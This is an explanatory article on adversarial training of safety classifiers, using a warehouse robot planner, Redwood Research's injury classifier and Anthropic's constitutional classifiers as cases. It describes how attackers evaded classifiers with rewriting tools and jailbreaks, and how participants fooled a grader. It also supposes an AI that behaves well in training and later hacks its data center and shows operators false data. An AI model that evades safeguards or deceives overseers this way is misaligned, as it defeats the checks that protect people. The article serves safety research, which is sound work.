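# Adversarial training of safety classifiers that a planner searches against

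## Safety classifiers, planners and adversarial training

A safety classifier is a learned model that marks a text, a situation or a plan as safe or harmful. Developers use one to check what another system proposes before it can affect people. For example, the classifier might block a chatbot's draft reply or reject a robot's planned movements. Researchers also call it a labeler, or a grader when it gives a score that another system tries to maximize.

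Adversarial training is a common way to try to correct a classifier's worst mistakes. People or programs search for cases that the classifier gets wrong. An overseer (the person, AI or test whose verdict counts as true) labels those cases correctly, the developers train the classifier on them, and the search starts again. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) did this in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* with a classifier that detects injuries in fiction, and they paid contractors to look for its mistakes.

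A planner searches over action sequences for one whose predicted outcome scores best. Like a hired attacker, it can act as an adversary to a safety classifier, even when nobody intends to fool the classifier. If a harmful plan scores well and the classifier passes it, the search can end on that plan.

A warehouse robot might carry boxes from shelves to pallets while people work in the same aisles. It predicts the results of its movements, searches for the plan that delivers the box soonest, and rejects any plan that a classifier marks "a person gets hurt". The robot needs three learned parts: an encoder that turns camera images into numbers, a model of how those numbers change when the robot acts, and a safety classifier that takes those numbers as input. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) lists the same three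 parts for this kind of safe control.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

The classifier gives each plan a score, say between 0 and 1, where a higher score means injury looks more likely. The developers pick a threshold, and the robot refuses every plan that scores above it. A miss (or false negative) is a harmful plan that the classifier passes as safe, and a false alarm (or false positive) is a safe plan that the robot refuses.

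Suppose overseers go through 10,000 recorded plans and find 100 that would hurt someone. With invented but plausible figures, the developers might see this:

| Threshold | Misses among 100 harmful plans | False alarms among 9,900 safe plans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 99 |
| 0.10 | 3 | 990 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 2,970 |

From the top row to the bottom row, misses fall by 90% and false alarms increase thirtyfold. A threshold of zero would eliminate the remaining misses, but the robot would never move. Changing the threshold reduces one type of error only by increasing the other, while better training can reduce both.

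Measurements show the same trade-off between blocking unsafe actions and allowing safe ones. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, simulated a ball that has to get through a maze without touching the walls or a block. When they set the threshold to let through at most 20% of the unsafe actions, the best of their three filters refused 4.4% of the safe ones. When they lowered that limit to 0.2%, it refused 28%.

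The bottom row of the table may be misleading. One miss in 100 harmful plans is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from well under 0.1% to about 5%. More importantly, a miss rate depends on how the cases were selected. The overseers counted misses among recorded plans, but a robot that searches for its plans selects them differently, so the measured rate may not apply to it.

### One planning step

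The robot cannot try out a plan on a real worker, so it tests the plan in a world model, a learned model that predicts what follows from a sequence of actions. The world model represents the scene as a list of numbers called the latent state. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress that the model learns this state from past observations and that it may not match the physical situation.

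1. The encoder turns the current camera images into a latent state.
2. The planner draws, say, 1,000 action sequences at random, each a few movements long.
3. For each sequence, the world model predicts the latent state after the first movement, feeds that prediction back in to predict the state after the second, and continues to the end.
4. The classifier scores the predicted states, and the planner discards every sequence that contains a state above the threshold.
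5. From what remains, the planner keeps the 20 or so sequences with the best predicted outcomes, here the ones that bring the box nearest to its pallet.
6. The planner computes the average and the spread of those 20, draws 1,000 new sequences around them, and returns to step 3.

After about ten rounds, the robot carries out the first movements of the resulting plan, looks at the scene again and replans. Without the discarding step, this is the cross-entropy method (CEM), which runs on real hardware. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) use it to plan for a robot arm, with 4,096 sequences per round, 15 rounds for the first plan and 10 for each later one. They keep the best 20 sequences, look five steps ahead and execute two actions before replanning. With these settings, an episode of 20 actions requires ten plans and about 430,000 predicted futures.

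RoboJEPA has no safety classifier, but other groups have built what it lacks. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to detect latent states that violate a constraint, sets its threshold on held-out data and uses it during planning, though with a different type of planner. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) filters the candidates inside CEM, much as in step 4.

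Roldan Sanchez and colleagues also address a case missing from the list above, in which the filter rejects every candidate. An older method, constrained CEM, moves the search toward smaller violations until enough candidates pass. In a navigation task where reaching the goal required breaking one of two rules, it broke neither and failed to reach the goal in all 40 runs. Their method ranks the rules instead. When no candidate satisfies them all, it keeps those that satisfy the higher-ranked rules and come closest to satisfying the rule that eliminated the remaining candidates.

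In the warehouse, if the robot responds to a batch of refused plans by keeping the ones with the lowest injury scores, the search directly minimizes the classifier's score. Discarding refused plans puts less pressure on the classifier, because the search uses only whether each plan passed. But a dangerous plan that the classifier misses will still be among the 20 survivors if it delivers the box quickly, and the next round will sample similar plans. The loop doesn't allow for errors in the classifier. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) criticizes constrained CEM for the same flaw, since it treats its cost estimates as true.

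### Adversarial examples and the min-max problem

Research on searching for inputs that a classifier gets wrong began with images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the tiny change to each that would most increase the network's error. The changed images looked almost the same to a person, but the network misclassified them. The same changes could also make a second network, trained on different images, misclassify them, so the errors were not specific to one training run. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a fast way to produce such images and trained a network on them.

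Many papers since then have used "adversarial example" to mean a slightly altered input. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, prefer to define it more broadly, as any input that an attacker has designed to make the model err. The broader definition is the useful one for a planner, with a small change. An adversarial example is then an input found by searching for one that the model gets wrong, or by a search that has the same effect without being designed to.

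Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an ordinary input, y its true label and θ the classifier's parameters. The loss L grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. For the inner maximum, the attacker adds to x whichever change δ, from a set S of allowed changes, makes the loss largest. The developers choose θ to make this maximum loss small on average over ordinary inputs. In practice, they run an attack on the current classifier, train it on the inputs the attack finds and repeat.

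With S limited to small changes of each pixel, Mądry and colleagues trained a network that kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits against the strongest attacks they tried. On small color photographs the figure was 46%. If the loss stays small for every change in S, a defender can guarantee that no allowed attack succeeds. That guarantee doesn't cover changes outside S, so a classifier that withstands small pixel changes may still fail when someone rotates the picture a little. It is also impossible to compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and never found a point with unusually high loss. This is good evidence that gradient-based attacks will not find one, though they grant that isolated points with higher loss may exist.

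### Attacks without a starting point

Gilmer and colleagues set out a scale of how much freedom an attacker has. The most restricted attacker is given an ordinary input and may change it only in ways that no human could notice. A less restricted attacker may make obvious changes but must preserve the content, as when someone films a boxing match off a television screen to get a pirated stream past a copyright filter. An attacker with more freedom still may build an input from scratch, but it must look real or include particular content. The least restricted attacker may use any input.

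The far end is what "unrestricted" means here. (Usage varies: *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing such attacks on images, found the term used loosely, often for large changes to a given picture that leave its meaning intact.) The min-max problem then loses its starting point x and becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{x \in X} L(\theta,\, x,\, y^{*}(x))$$

where X contains every possible input and y*(x) is the overseer's verdict on x. The verdict is the expensive part. A picture of a panda with a few pixels changed is still a picture of a panda, so a restricted attack inherits its true label for free. An unrestricted attack produces something that nobody has labeled.

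*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest of this kind. Attackers could submit any image, provided a panel of people agreed unanimously that it showed a bird or that it showed a bicycle. The classifier could abstain when unsure, but it would lose if it gave a single confident wrong answer.

The warehouse robot's search belongs at this end of the scale. It draws sequences from a wide distribution and pursues the good ones, however different they are, rather than slightly altering a plan that an overseer has approved. Real planners do limit their samples. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) restricts each movement of a robot arm to about 13 centimeters because its world model was trained on few larger ones. This limit resembles the set S of small allowed changes, but it only keeps each movement small. It does not keep the plan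 close to one with a known label, so a series of short movements can still bring the arm into someone's face.

The planner also moves after the defender. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defender has a large advantage when the attacker must go first, since the defender can collect the attacks and train on them. Here, the robot's developers freeze the classifier before the planner starts searching. The planner can then query it on every candidate, limited only by computing time.

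A planner has less freedom than an entrant in the bird-or-bicycle contest in that it can show the classifier only latent states that the world model predicts for some sequence of actions. Because the classifier receives only these predictions, it can judge them correctly and still pass a plan that hurts someone, if the world model wrongly predicts a harmless future. Tian, Wen and Li (2026) show in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* that CEM does find errors of this kind in the world model. They used no safety classifier, so their result is about the search and the predictions.

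A planner can exploit a classifier's mistakes without any intent to do so. It searches for a quick delivery, and a quick route may be one that the classifier wrongly labels safe, such as a shortcut across a spot where a worker is kneeling. Gilmer and colleagues treat adversarial examples as a case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being useful once somebody optimizes for it, with or without malice.

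### Three meanings of "robust"

People who call a classifier robust may be claiming any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

They may mean that the classifier is miss-free, that is, it passes no harmful input. Brown and colleagues wanted this, and required entrants to publish their code so that a winning model would have no confident mistakes, not just mistakes that are hard to find. But a model won by going 90 days without a successful attack, which measures how hard its mistakes are to find. No finite number of failed attacks can show that a classifier has no misses. A proof covering every possible input could show this. Short of that, one can try to prove it for a restricted set of inputs, such as the small pixel changes above.

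Calling a classifier robust may also mean that finding an input it misses takes more time or computing power than the adversary has. Mądry and colleagues compare this with cryptography, which assumes an attacker with limited computing power. Ziegler and colleagues measured something similar when they timed how long contractors needed to find the next failure. Robustness of this kind depends on the adversary's resources and tools, so a classifier that holds up against a person searching for an afternoon may fail against a program running on a computing cluster.

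The remaining claim is that the classifier has a bounded miss rate under a stated search, meaning that if cases arise in a specified way, at most a given share of the harmful ones gets through. Misses may still exist and may even be easy to find. Mootz and colleagues offer a bound of this type for their maze, and it covers actions drawn at random, like those in their recorded data. They leave actions proposed by a planner to future work, and those are the ones that matter for the warehouse robot.

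A classifier with no misses would also satisfy the other two claims, but otherwise the claims imply little about each other. Misses could be extremely rare among random plans and still be easy to find for a search that improves its candidates each round. They could also be hard for people to think of and still be very close to the fastest route to the pallet.

Red-teaming is the organized attempt to make a system fail before real adversaries do. It mostly shows how long certain people, with certain tools, needed to find the next failure. It is hard to say what such a result implies for a planner that searches hundreds of thousands of predicted futures in one short job and keeps the best.

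## High-stakes reliability and the injury classifier

Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, hoped to train an injury classifier until nobody could find a failure in it. They used injuries in fiction as a stand-in for the catastrophes that a future AI system might cause. They called their goal high-stakes reliability, which means avoiding even one catastrophic failure in deployment while still doing the task well.

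The definition combines a measure of ordinary performance with a description of what counts as a catastrophe. Ziegler and colleagues also assume that an overseer can recognize a catastrophe in any example during training, but is too slow or expensive to check every output later. People might closely examine tens of thousands of outputs, but not hundreds of millions.

Most machine learning aims at good average-case performance, where a rare error costs little. Suppose that each output of a system fails independently with probability p. The chance that N outputs contain no failure at all is

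$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

A system that fails once in 10,000 outputs looks excellent on average, but over 100 million outputs it fails about 10,000 times. To have a 99% chance of no failures over that many outputs, its failure rate has to be about one in 10 billion. Nobody can measure a rate that low by reading outputs, so Ziegler and colleagues instead measure how often the classifier fails on text that attackers wrote to defeat it, and how long an attacker needs to find a new failure.

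### Learning with catastrophes

The idea comes from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who also proposed the Redwood project. In *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), he defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we would not accept it even once, such as a self-driving car speeding up to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian.

In Christiano's model, an agent goes through a series of episodes. Each episode produces a transcript of what the agent observed and did, and a reward between 0 and 1. An oracle, in the simplest case a human reviewer, can tell whether a transcript is catastrophic. During training, the developers may show the oracle any transcript, including ones they made up. After deployment, there is no time to ask the oracle, and a single catastrophe means failure. The model evaluates a training method by the probability of a catastrophe and the total reward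 if none happens.

If the developers could ask the oracle unlimited questions, the problem would be easy. Before each episode, they would run the agent in every possible environment, train it on any catastrophic transcript with a reward of −1, and repeat until no catastrophes remained. But the number of environments is astronomically large. Christiano therefore replaces the full search with a second learner, an adversary that acts as the environment and wins whenever the agent causes a catastrophe. If the adversary wins none of N games, the real episode begins. The hope is that the real world cannot produce a catastrophe that the adversary could not. Christiano saw serious problems with this approach and did not expect it to work on its own.

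The oracle has to judge the agent's decisions as well as the outcome. As a commenter under the essay pointed out, an environment could produce harm whatever the agent did, so no agent could pass if only the outcome counted. For example, a worker may jump in front of a robot that has no time to brake, and a classifier of plans cannot be expected to prevent that.

In 2018 Christiano also distinguished benign failures from malign ones. In a benign failure, the system performs badly in a situation it can't handle. It may behave erratically or serve an outside attacker. In a malign failure, the system still acts competently but pursues a goal that nobody intended. Christiano thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case, and hoped mainly for guarantees against malign ones. The injury classifier was an odd test by this standard, since nearly all of its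 failures were benign, such as misreading a sentence about a stabbing and passing it as safe.

### Filtering a story generator

Redwood built a system that takes three sentences of fan fiction and has to add a fourth that introduces no new injury. A 2.7-billion-parameter language model proposes a sentence, and the classifier scores it. If the score is above the threshold, the model proposes another, up to 100 times.

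Labelers counted a new sentence as injurious if, on the most natural reading, it described a person or animal suffering harm at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, or showed that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. Illness and death counted too. Ziegler and colleagues wanted a task simple enough for a large team of non-experts to judge, but for which no program could supply the right answers.

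The classifier was a network of 304 million parameters, small even then. Its first training set had 166,210 labeled snippets, each a prompt and its continuation, and about 10% were injurious. Injuries are rare in ordinary fan fiction, so the team used rules of thumb to find likely passages, such as searching for "sliced" near a word like "sword" and away from words like "bread". More than 100 people labeled snippets, and during training the team treated their "unsure" answers as injuries.

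Three rounds of attack followed. After each one, the team trained a new classifier on all the data so far and removed enough ordinary snippets to keep the total at 166,210.

In the manual round, contractors wrote their own snippets on a web page that displayed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if it scored below 5% and they believed it was injurious. The round produced 1,492 training snippets, and labelers judged 46% of them injurious.

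For the paraphrase round, the language model GPT-3 rewrote the contractors' snippets with new names and details. The team kept only rewrites that the classifier passed, and people labeled them again. That added 12,514 snippets, 21% of them injurious.

In the tool-assisted round, contractors started from an injurious snippet. The page highlighted the words that most influenced the score. Clicking a word opened a menu of plausible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score. The round produced 4,904 training snippets, 62% of them injurious.

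One recorded session shows how the tool worked. In the original snippet, the narrator expects to search over a hundred bodies in a ruined building, and the classifier scored it at 0.67. After some replacements the score fell to 0.27, then 0.066. It rose to 0.11 when the attacker added a clause by hand, but 23 minutes after the start it had fallen to 0.002. By then the snippet described the narrator "tearing around" among mummified bodies, and it was written in stilted English that few fan fiction writers would produce.

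People did the attacking because only they could judge whether a snippet was really injurious. Redwood also tried training a language model as the attacker, rewarding it for text on which two classifiers disagreed, but it often found false alarms instead of misses, and its examples were repetitive. Ziegler and colleagues had reason to expect trouble, because a model that could tell which snippets the classifier had wrongly passed would be a better classifier, and the developers should use it as one. Ziegler later called this argument somewhat overstated, in an August 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, because people label what such an attacker finds, and those labels are new information. The argument also doesn't rule out misses being found by a planner, which can exploit them without knowing that the plan is harmful.

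### What adversarial training changed

For the main test, Ziegler and colleagues collected 100,033 new snippets at random, and labelers found 2,447 injurious ones. The team set each classifier's threshold as low as it could without making the stories noticeably worse.

| Classifier trained on | Threshold | Misses among 2,447 injurious snippets | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary snippets only | 0.174% | 2 | 25.5% |
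| + manual attacks | 0.208% | 3 | 27.0% |
| + paraphrases | 0.174% | 2 | 27.8% |
| + tool-assisted attacks | 0.18% | 2 | 24.5% |

These thresholds are extremely strict. A classifier rejected any sentence that scored above about one in 500, which meant rejecting a quarter of the harmless sentences. This barely lowered the quality of the stories, as raters preferred filtered sentences to unfiltered ones just over 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

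That is partly luck in the choice of task, because a story can go on in many equally good ways. On AXRP, the interviewer, Daniel Filan, contrasted this with Go, where few moves lead to a win, and Ziegler guessed that such tasks would not allow equally strict thresholds without a real loss in performance. The warehouse robot may be closer to Go. If only three routes reach the pallet in time, a classifier that wrongly rejects a quarter of all safe plans could easily reject one of them.

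The miss rate on random snippets also differs slightly from the failure rate of the whole system. When a prompt stops in the middle of a sword fight, most continuations may be injurious, so the generator has to make many attempts, and each one gives the classifier another chance to err. Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this by giving such prompts more weight. For example, if a classifier accepts one in 20 continuations of a prompt, each accepted continuation counts 20 times. They estimated that between 2.2 and 4.9 of every 100,000 filtered sentences would still contain an injury, depending on the classifier.

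Contractors took about twice as long to find a failure in the final classifier as in the original. The average time rose from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool, and from 20 minutes to 44 without it. The experiment without the tool was smaller, and its increase could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5-fold to 3.5-fold.

The final classifier also caught most of the attacks aimed at its predecessors. Attacks aimed at the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier classifiers, so its remaining weaknesses were mostly old ones that training had failed to remove.

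### Why the miss rate did not move

Adversarial training made the classifier twice as hard to attack, but it missed just as many random injuries as before. One reason is that the test could hardly have shown an improvement, because the original classifier missed only two injuries. If adversarial training had halved the true miss rate, so that one miss was expected instead of two, the classifier would still have missed two or more about a quarter of the time.

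The labels were not precise enough either. Two labelers disagreed about 391 of the 100,033 snippets, and a third person settled those cases. A miscommunication with the labeling company had also removed the "unsure" option, so labelers had to mark borderline snippets as injurious or not. Between them, the four classifiers missed four different snippets, and on review the researchers thought only one was clearly injurious. In that one, a character sighs that she won't die forgotten, "Not like Alex." The final classifier caught it and missed two vaguer ones, including a remark that Logan "didn't look so good" the last time someone saw him, which might mean only that he was drunk. By the researchers' judgment, the final classifier missed no clear injuries, but one clear case is too little evidence to conclude much in either direction.

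The other reason is that snippets from the attacks look very different from ordinary fan fiction. Training on them changes how the classifier scores text that almost never appears in a random sample, so there was little reason to expect much effect on the random test. Ziegler said on AXRP that the result was "not that surprising" in hindsight, though the team had hoped for more.

Both measurements matter if the worry is an AI system that behaves well in training and plans to misbehave later. It could wait for a clear sign that it is in the real world, or it could misbehave at random so rarely that testing is unlikely to catch it. Ziegler loosely matched the attack time to waiting for a sign and the random miss rate to rare random misbehavior. A planner also moves away from ordinary cases, so the attack time is the more relevant measurement for it, but that time depends heavily on who is attacking.

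Later work has tried to estimate the probability of rare failures without first observing one. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* discusses the shortcomings of adversarial training and proposes estimating the probability that a model's output triggers a catastrophe detector, for inputs drawn from a given distribution. A good estimate would help with the problem of comparing two misses with three. But it would apply to only one distribution of inputs, and a planner draws its plans from a different one in every round of its search.

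### The correction

In September 2022 the team backed away from the optimistic tone of its first announcement. A post under Ziegler's username, dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*, reported that the project had fallen "well short" of its target, a system that never produced an injury as far as its developers could tell.

The correction's most striking evidence is a snippet that Nate Thomas of Redwood built with the rewriting tool in about 40 minutes. After a gentle scene in a garden, it continues with "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly", followed by a string of odd phrases about patrol vehicles and nighttime spying. The classifier gave the snippet a 0.10% chance of being injurious, well below the threshold. The appendix of Ziegler and colleagues already included a similar example, in which a character's heart explodes, that took a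 researcher about an hour to find.

These two examples weaken the main positive result. The 26-minute average came from contractors, who mostly found borderline injuries. Ziegler and colleagues had noticed that the later classifiers' failures seemed less severe, but they based this on one researcher's ratings of ten snippets per classifier, all found by the same contractors. When researchers with different habits attacked the final classifier, they found explicit deaths in well under a working day.

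The team also checked how the classifier scored the kind of attacks it had trained on, using an ordinary threshold of 50%. More than 99% of the tool-assisted snippets in a held-out set scored below it, even though labelers had judged most snippets of this kind injurious (62% of those in the training set by the paper's count, 79% by the correction's). At the strict threshold, the same classifier missed very few of the held-out injuries, so most of those snippets must have scored between 0.2% and 50%. Training had raised their scores slightly, which was enough to put them above the strict threshold.

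dmz suspected that much of the measured gain came from telltale signs. The classifier may have learned to recognize the style of the attacks, such as the stilted wording that the tool produced, and to be wary of that style without getting better at spotting injuries. This would explain why it did better against familiar attacks and still passed an explicit death. The evidence doesn't fit perfectly, though. A classifier that fully recognized the style would learn that most such snippets are injurious and score them above 50%. If it did learn telltale signs, it learned them weakly.

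### Was it a negative result?

The correction attributes the problems to several choices that a second attempt could change. The team told contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping the snippet injurious, so they tended to write borderline cases. In one typical example, a remark implies that someone's throat was cut the day before. Training on such examples did little to prepare the classifier for severe injuries such as exploding eyes. The team could have rewarded contractors for writing about severe injuries instead.

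It also updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks, and many contractors found a simple trick and kept reusing it. With frequent updates, each trick would have stopped working sooner, and contractors would have had to explore other kinds of text. In time they might have had to write attacks that looked like ordinary stories, which would also remove the telltale signs.

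A third problem was that about 6,000 human-written attacks were too few for such a small model to learn much from. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024) offers some support for this explanation. In its experiments, larger models were clearly more robust after adversarial training, but size alone helped little. Those experiments used simpler attacks, such as adding a few meaningless tokens to a spam email. Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to do much better at the injury task but still leave them in "qualitatively the same situation", because even the best models of the time failed to understand many things that people understand.

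Ziegler also regretted the broad definition of injury, which filled the final test with ambiguous cases. He said on AXRP that the team should have used a narrow definition for the test and a wider one for training, to leave a safety margin between them.

For these reasons, dmz denied that the project had demonstrated a negative result. Poor training choices could explain the outcome, so the outcome gave little evidence about what a better-run project might achieve. The best argument for this view is the model's failure to fit the attacks, since a fair test of the method requires at least a model that learned from the corrections.

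Still, this defense is a little too convenient, because almost every failed project has flaws that are easy to identify afterward, and Redwood didn't try its proposed fixes on this task. When a reader asked why the team was stopping instead of trying them, Ziegler answered that the changes would mean "basically starting over from scratch" and that the team would learn faster from simpler tasks. The team moved to tasks where a program can check the answers. Earlier work on images also gave some reason for caution, since adversarially trained classifiers still made many mistakes even when attackers could change each picture only slightly.

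The result is evidence against the hope that a few thousand human-written attacks could make a small classifier's failures too hard to find. Training on those attacks roughly doubled the search time, but finding a failure still took less than an hour. The result doesn't show whether a larger model, with more varied attacks and frequent updates, would do far better. But a developer who wants to put such a classifier in front of a planner needs positive evidence that it works, and this project did not produce any.

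The classifier may have been good for its time. Thomas wrote that a sentiment classifier from Dynabench, Meta's project for collecting examples that fool models, seemed substantially less robust. This was one person's impression, but it suggests that Redwood set itself an unusually high standard.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. A reader asked under the correction whether anyone planned to, but got no reply. In the same discussion, Quintin Pope gave the exploding-eyes snippet to GPT-3, which missed the injury when asked directly but usually found it when told to go through the text step by step. Thomas replied that this was unsurprising, because the attack had targeted Redwood's classifier. To compare the two, someone would have to attack GPT-3 with the same tools and see how long it took. The same objection applies to any current model that reads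 the old snippets correctly, as today's best models very likely would.

The closest recent work, *IH-Challenge* (2026), addresses a different task. It is a dataset for training models to obey the right instructions when several conflict. In a test with 127 remote workers, who refined their attacks as they went, the workers succeeded against GPT-5-Mini on 36.2% of tasks. Training the model on the dataset reduced this to 11.7%, and adding a monitor that checked its outputs reduced it to 7.1%. The workers also made more attempts per task against the trained model. Training on adversarial cases can therefore help a modern model considerably, at least against attacks on the kind of task it was trained for, but a 7.1% success rate for remote workers is still far too high for high-stakes reliability.

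### Catastrophes that require competence

dmz thought the most important change was to the task. The injury classifier could fail by accident, whenever it didn't understand that a sentence described an injury. A larger model would make fewer of these mistakes, but researchers would learn little about alignment from that improvement, because even a system that was "trying its best" would make such mistakes.

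Redwood worries most about catastrophes that only a capable AI system could cause, such as hacking the data center where it runs and showing the operators false data so that everything looks fine. Avoiding every accidental injury requires a perfect understanding of injuries, but a system with the right incentives should find it easy to refrain from such an elaborate scheme. The correction calls this one of the core reasons for optimism about alignment.

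To study such cases with stories, the team could have counted only vividly described injuries and trained the generator to avoid them, with no separate classifier. A very weak generator would almost never write a vivid injury by chance, so one that did write them would have to know something about how such descriptions work and should be able to learn to avoid them. According to the correction, this might not work so neatly in practice.

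A planner's failures don't fit this picture well. In the warehouse, finding the quick route past the kneeling worker takes competence, which the search provides. The classifier contributes an ordinary mistake, one it might make once in 100,000 random plans. Together, the search and the classifier can behave like a system that seeks out that mistake.

Christiano noticed the same difficulty when separating malign from benign failures. Suppose a system predicts what people want and then searches all strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is even slightly wrong, the search works against what people actually want, so incompetence in one part of the system causes systematic harm. He hoped to avoid this by building systems that stay open to human correction instead of optimizing a learned target, but called that hope highly speculative.

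The advice to "just not do it" is also hard to apply to the kind of planner described earlier. The cross-entropy method has no learned behavior that training could change, so it avoids a dangerous plan only if the score or the classifier penalizes that plan. Developers could train a network to propose plans while avoiding harmful ones, much as Redwood suggested for the generator. But a search that then refines those proposals can reintroduce dangerous plans.

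The safety margin carries over more easily. The warehouse developers could train the classifier to refuse any plan that brings the robot within a meter of a person, and count only actual collisions as catastrophes. If the classifier then misjudged a distance slightly and passed a plan that came within 90 centimeters of someone, the robot would still hurt nobody. The margin would cause more false alarms in narrow aisles, and it would not help if the classifier failed to detect a person, for example by mistaking the kneeling worker for a box.

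## Robustness as the cost of the next failure: harm classifiers and Go programs

A classifier can be useful even if it has misses, though few people would call the final injury classifier robust when contractors with a rewriting tool needed only about 26 minutes to defeat it. Anyone with enough time and equipment can open a bank safe, and manufacturers rate safes by how long it takes. In this sense, a classifier is robust if finding the next miss takes more time or resources than the adversary has.

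Suppose each attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The attacker then expects to pay

$$\text{cost of the next failure} = \frac{c}{p}$$

If each attempt costs one cent and one in 100,000 succeeds, the expected cost of the next failure is $1,000. Developers can raise this cost by improving the classifier, which lowers the success rate, or by making each attempt more expensive, for instance by banning users whose requests the classifier repeatedly refuses. Bans have no effect on a planner that searches against the classifier, though a better classifier may also hold up against it.

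The most detailed measurements of this cost come from classifiers that guard chatbots.

### Training on a written constitution

Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its Claude chatbots from helping people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They worried mainly about universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a chatbot to get help it should refuse, and a universal one works on most of the dangerous questions in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, and an untrained person would need reliable help with nearly all of them.

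The training starts from a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language about which content Anthropic permits and which it forbids. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, permit explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbid helping someone purify restricted ones. The developers turn these rules into training data in four steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes questions for every category, with harmful and harmless answers.
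2. Other programs translate and rephrase this material, so that the classifier sees the same content in many forms.
3. A language model that has read descriptions of known jailbreaks writes new attacks. This is automated red-teaming.
4. The developers add a large pool of ordinary requests to keep false alarms down, and fine-tune language models on the whole set.

People label far less of this material than they did for the injury classifier. A text is labeled harmful mostly because a model wrote it for a forbidden category, so the labels depend on how well that model applied the constitution. But the developers get far more examples than contractors could write, and when a new danger appears, they can edit the constitution and generate new data.

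One of the resulting classifiers reads the user's prompt, and another reads the reply as the chatbot writes it. After every token (a word or part of a word), the reply classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful and cuts the reply off if the estimate passes the threshold.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours, a figure based partly on self-reported time. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten of the forbidden questions they were given with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

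The prototype's robustness came with too many false alarms for practical use. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's website. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. In automated tests, it blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, while the chatbot's own safety training blocked 14%. But the thousands of hours of human attack were aimed at the prototype, so the evidence for strong resistance came from a different system than the evidence for small increases in refusals and computing costs. Anthropic has since reported that its bug bounty on the first generation found one universal jailbreak.

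Sharma and colleagues also found that most of the highest-scoring reports exploited the grader, a language model that scored answers against a checklist, rather than getting past the classifiers. Participants earned money for high scores, and fooling the grader was the easier way to get them.

### Reading the whole exchange and the model's activations

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes a successor and the two systems that led to it. The original pair of classifiers checked prompts and replies separately, so it could miss a reply that looks harmless alone but is dangerous as an answer to a particular prompt. The researchers replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which checks the reply together with its prompt. It let through fewer attacks but needed 50% more computation.

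To reduce computation, the developers put a smaller classifier in front of a stronger one. The smaller classifier screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to the stronger classifier, which makes the decision. Because a false alarm at the first stage only triggers this second check, the developers can set a very strict threshold there without annoying users.

The production system goes further and replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula that reads the chatbot's own internal activations:

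$$p_t = \sigma(w^{\top}\psi_t + b)$$

Here ψ_t is the list of activations at token t, and w and b are the weights that the probe learns. The function σ turns the result into a probability of harm. The chatbot computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

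The probe's training labels apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful reply and a harmless one may begin with the same words. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to output a 50% probability of harm throughout that shared beginning. The developers therefore give most weight to the tokens where the probe's harm score is highest. They also average its scores over 16 tokens, so that a high score on one word doesn't stop a harmless reply.

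In production, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier. The final score gives the probe 55% of the weight and the classifier 45%. This combination works better than either part alone or two separate classifiers together, because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

The probe is also the most similar to the warehouse robot's safety classifier, since both read a learned model's internal numbers. Anthropic argues that the chatbot's activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final output. But a planner can get past such a classifier without deliberately manipulating anything.

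### One failure in 198,000 attempts

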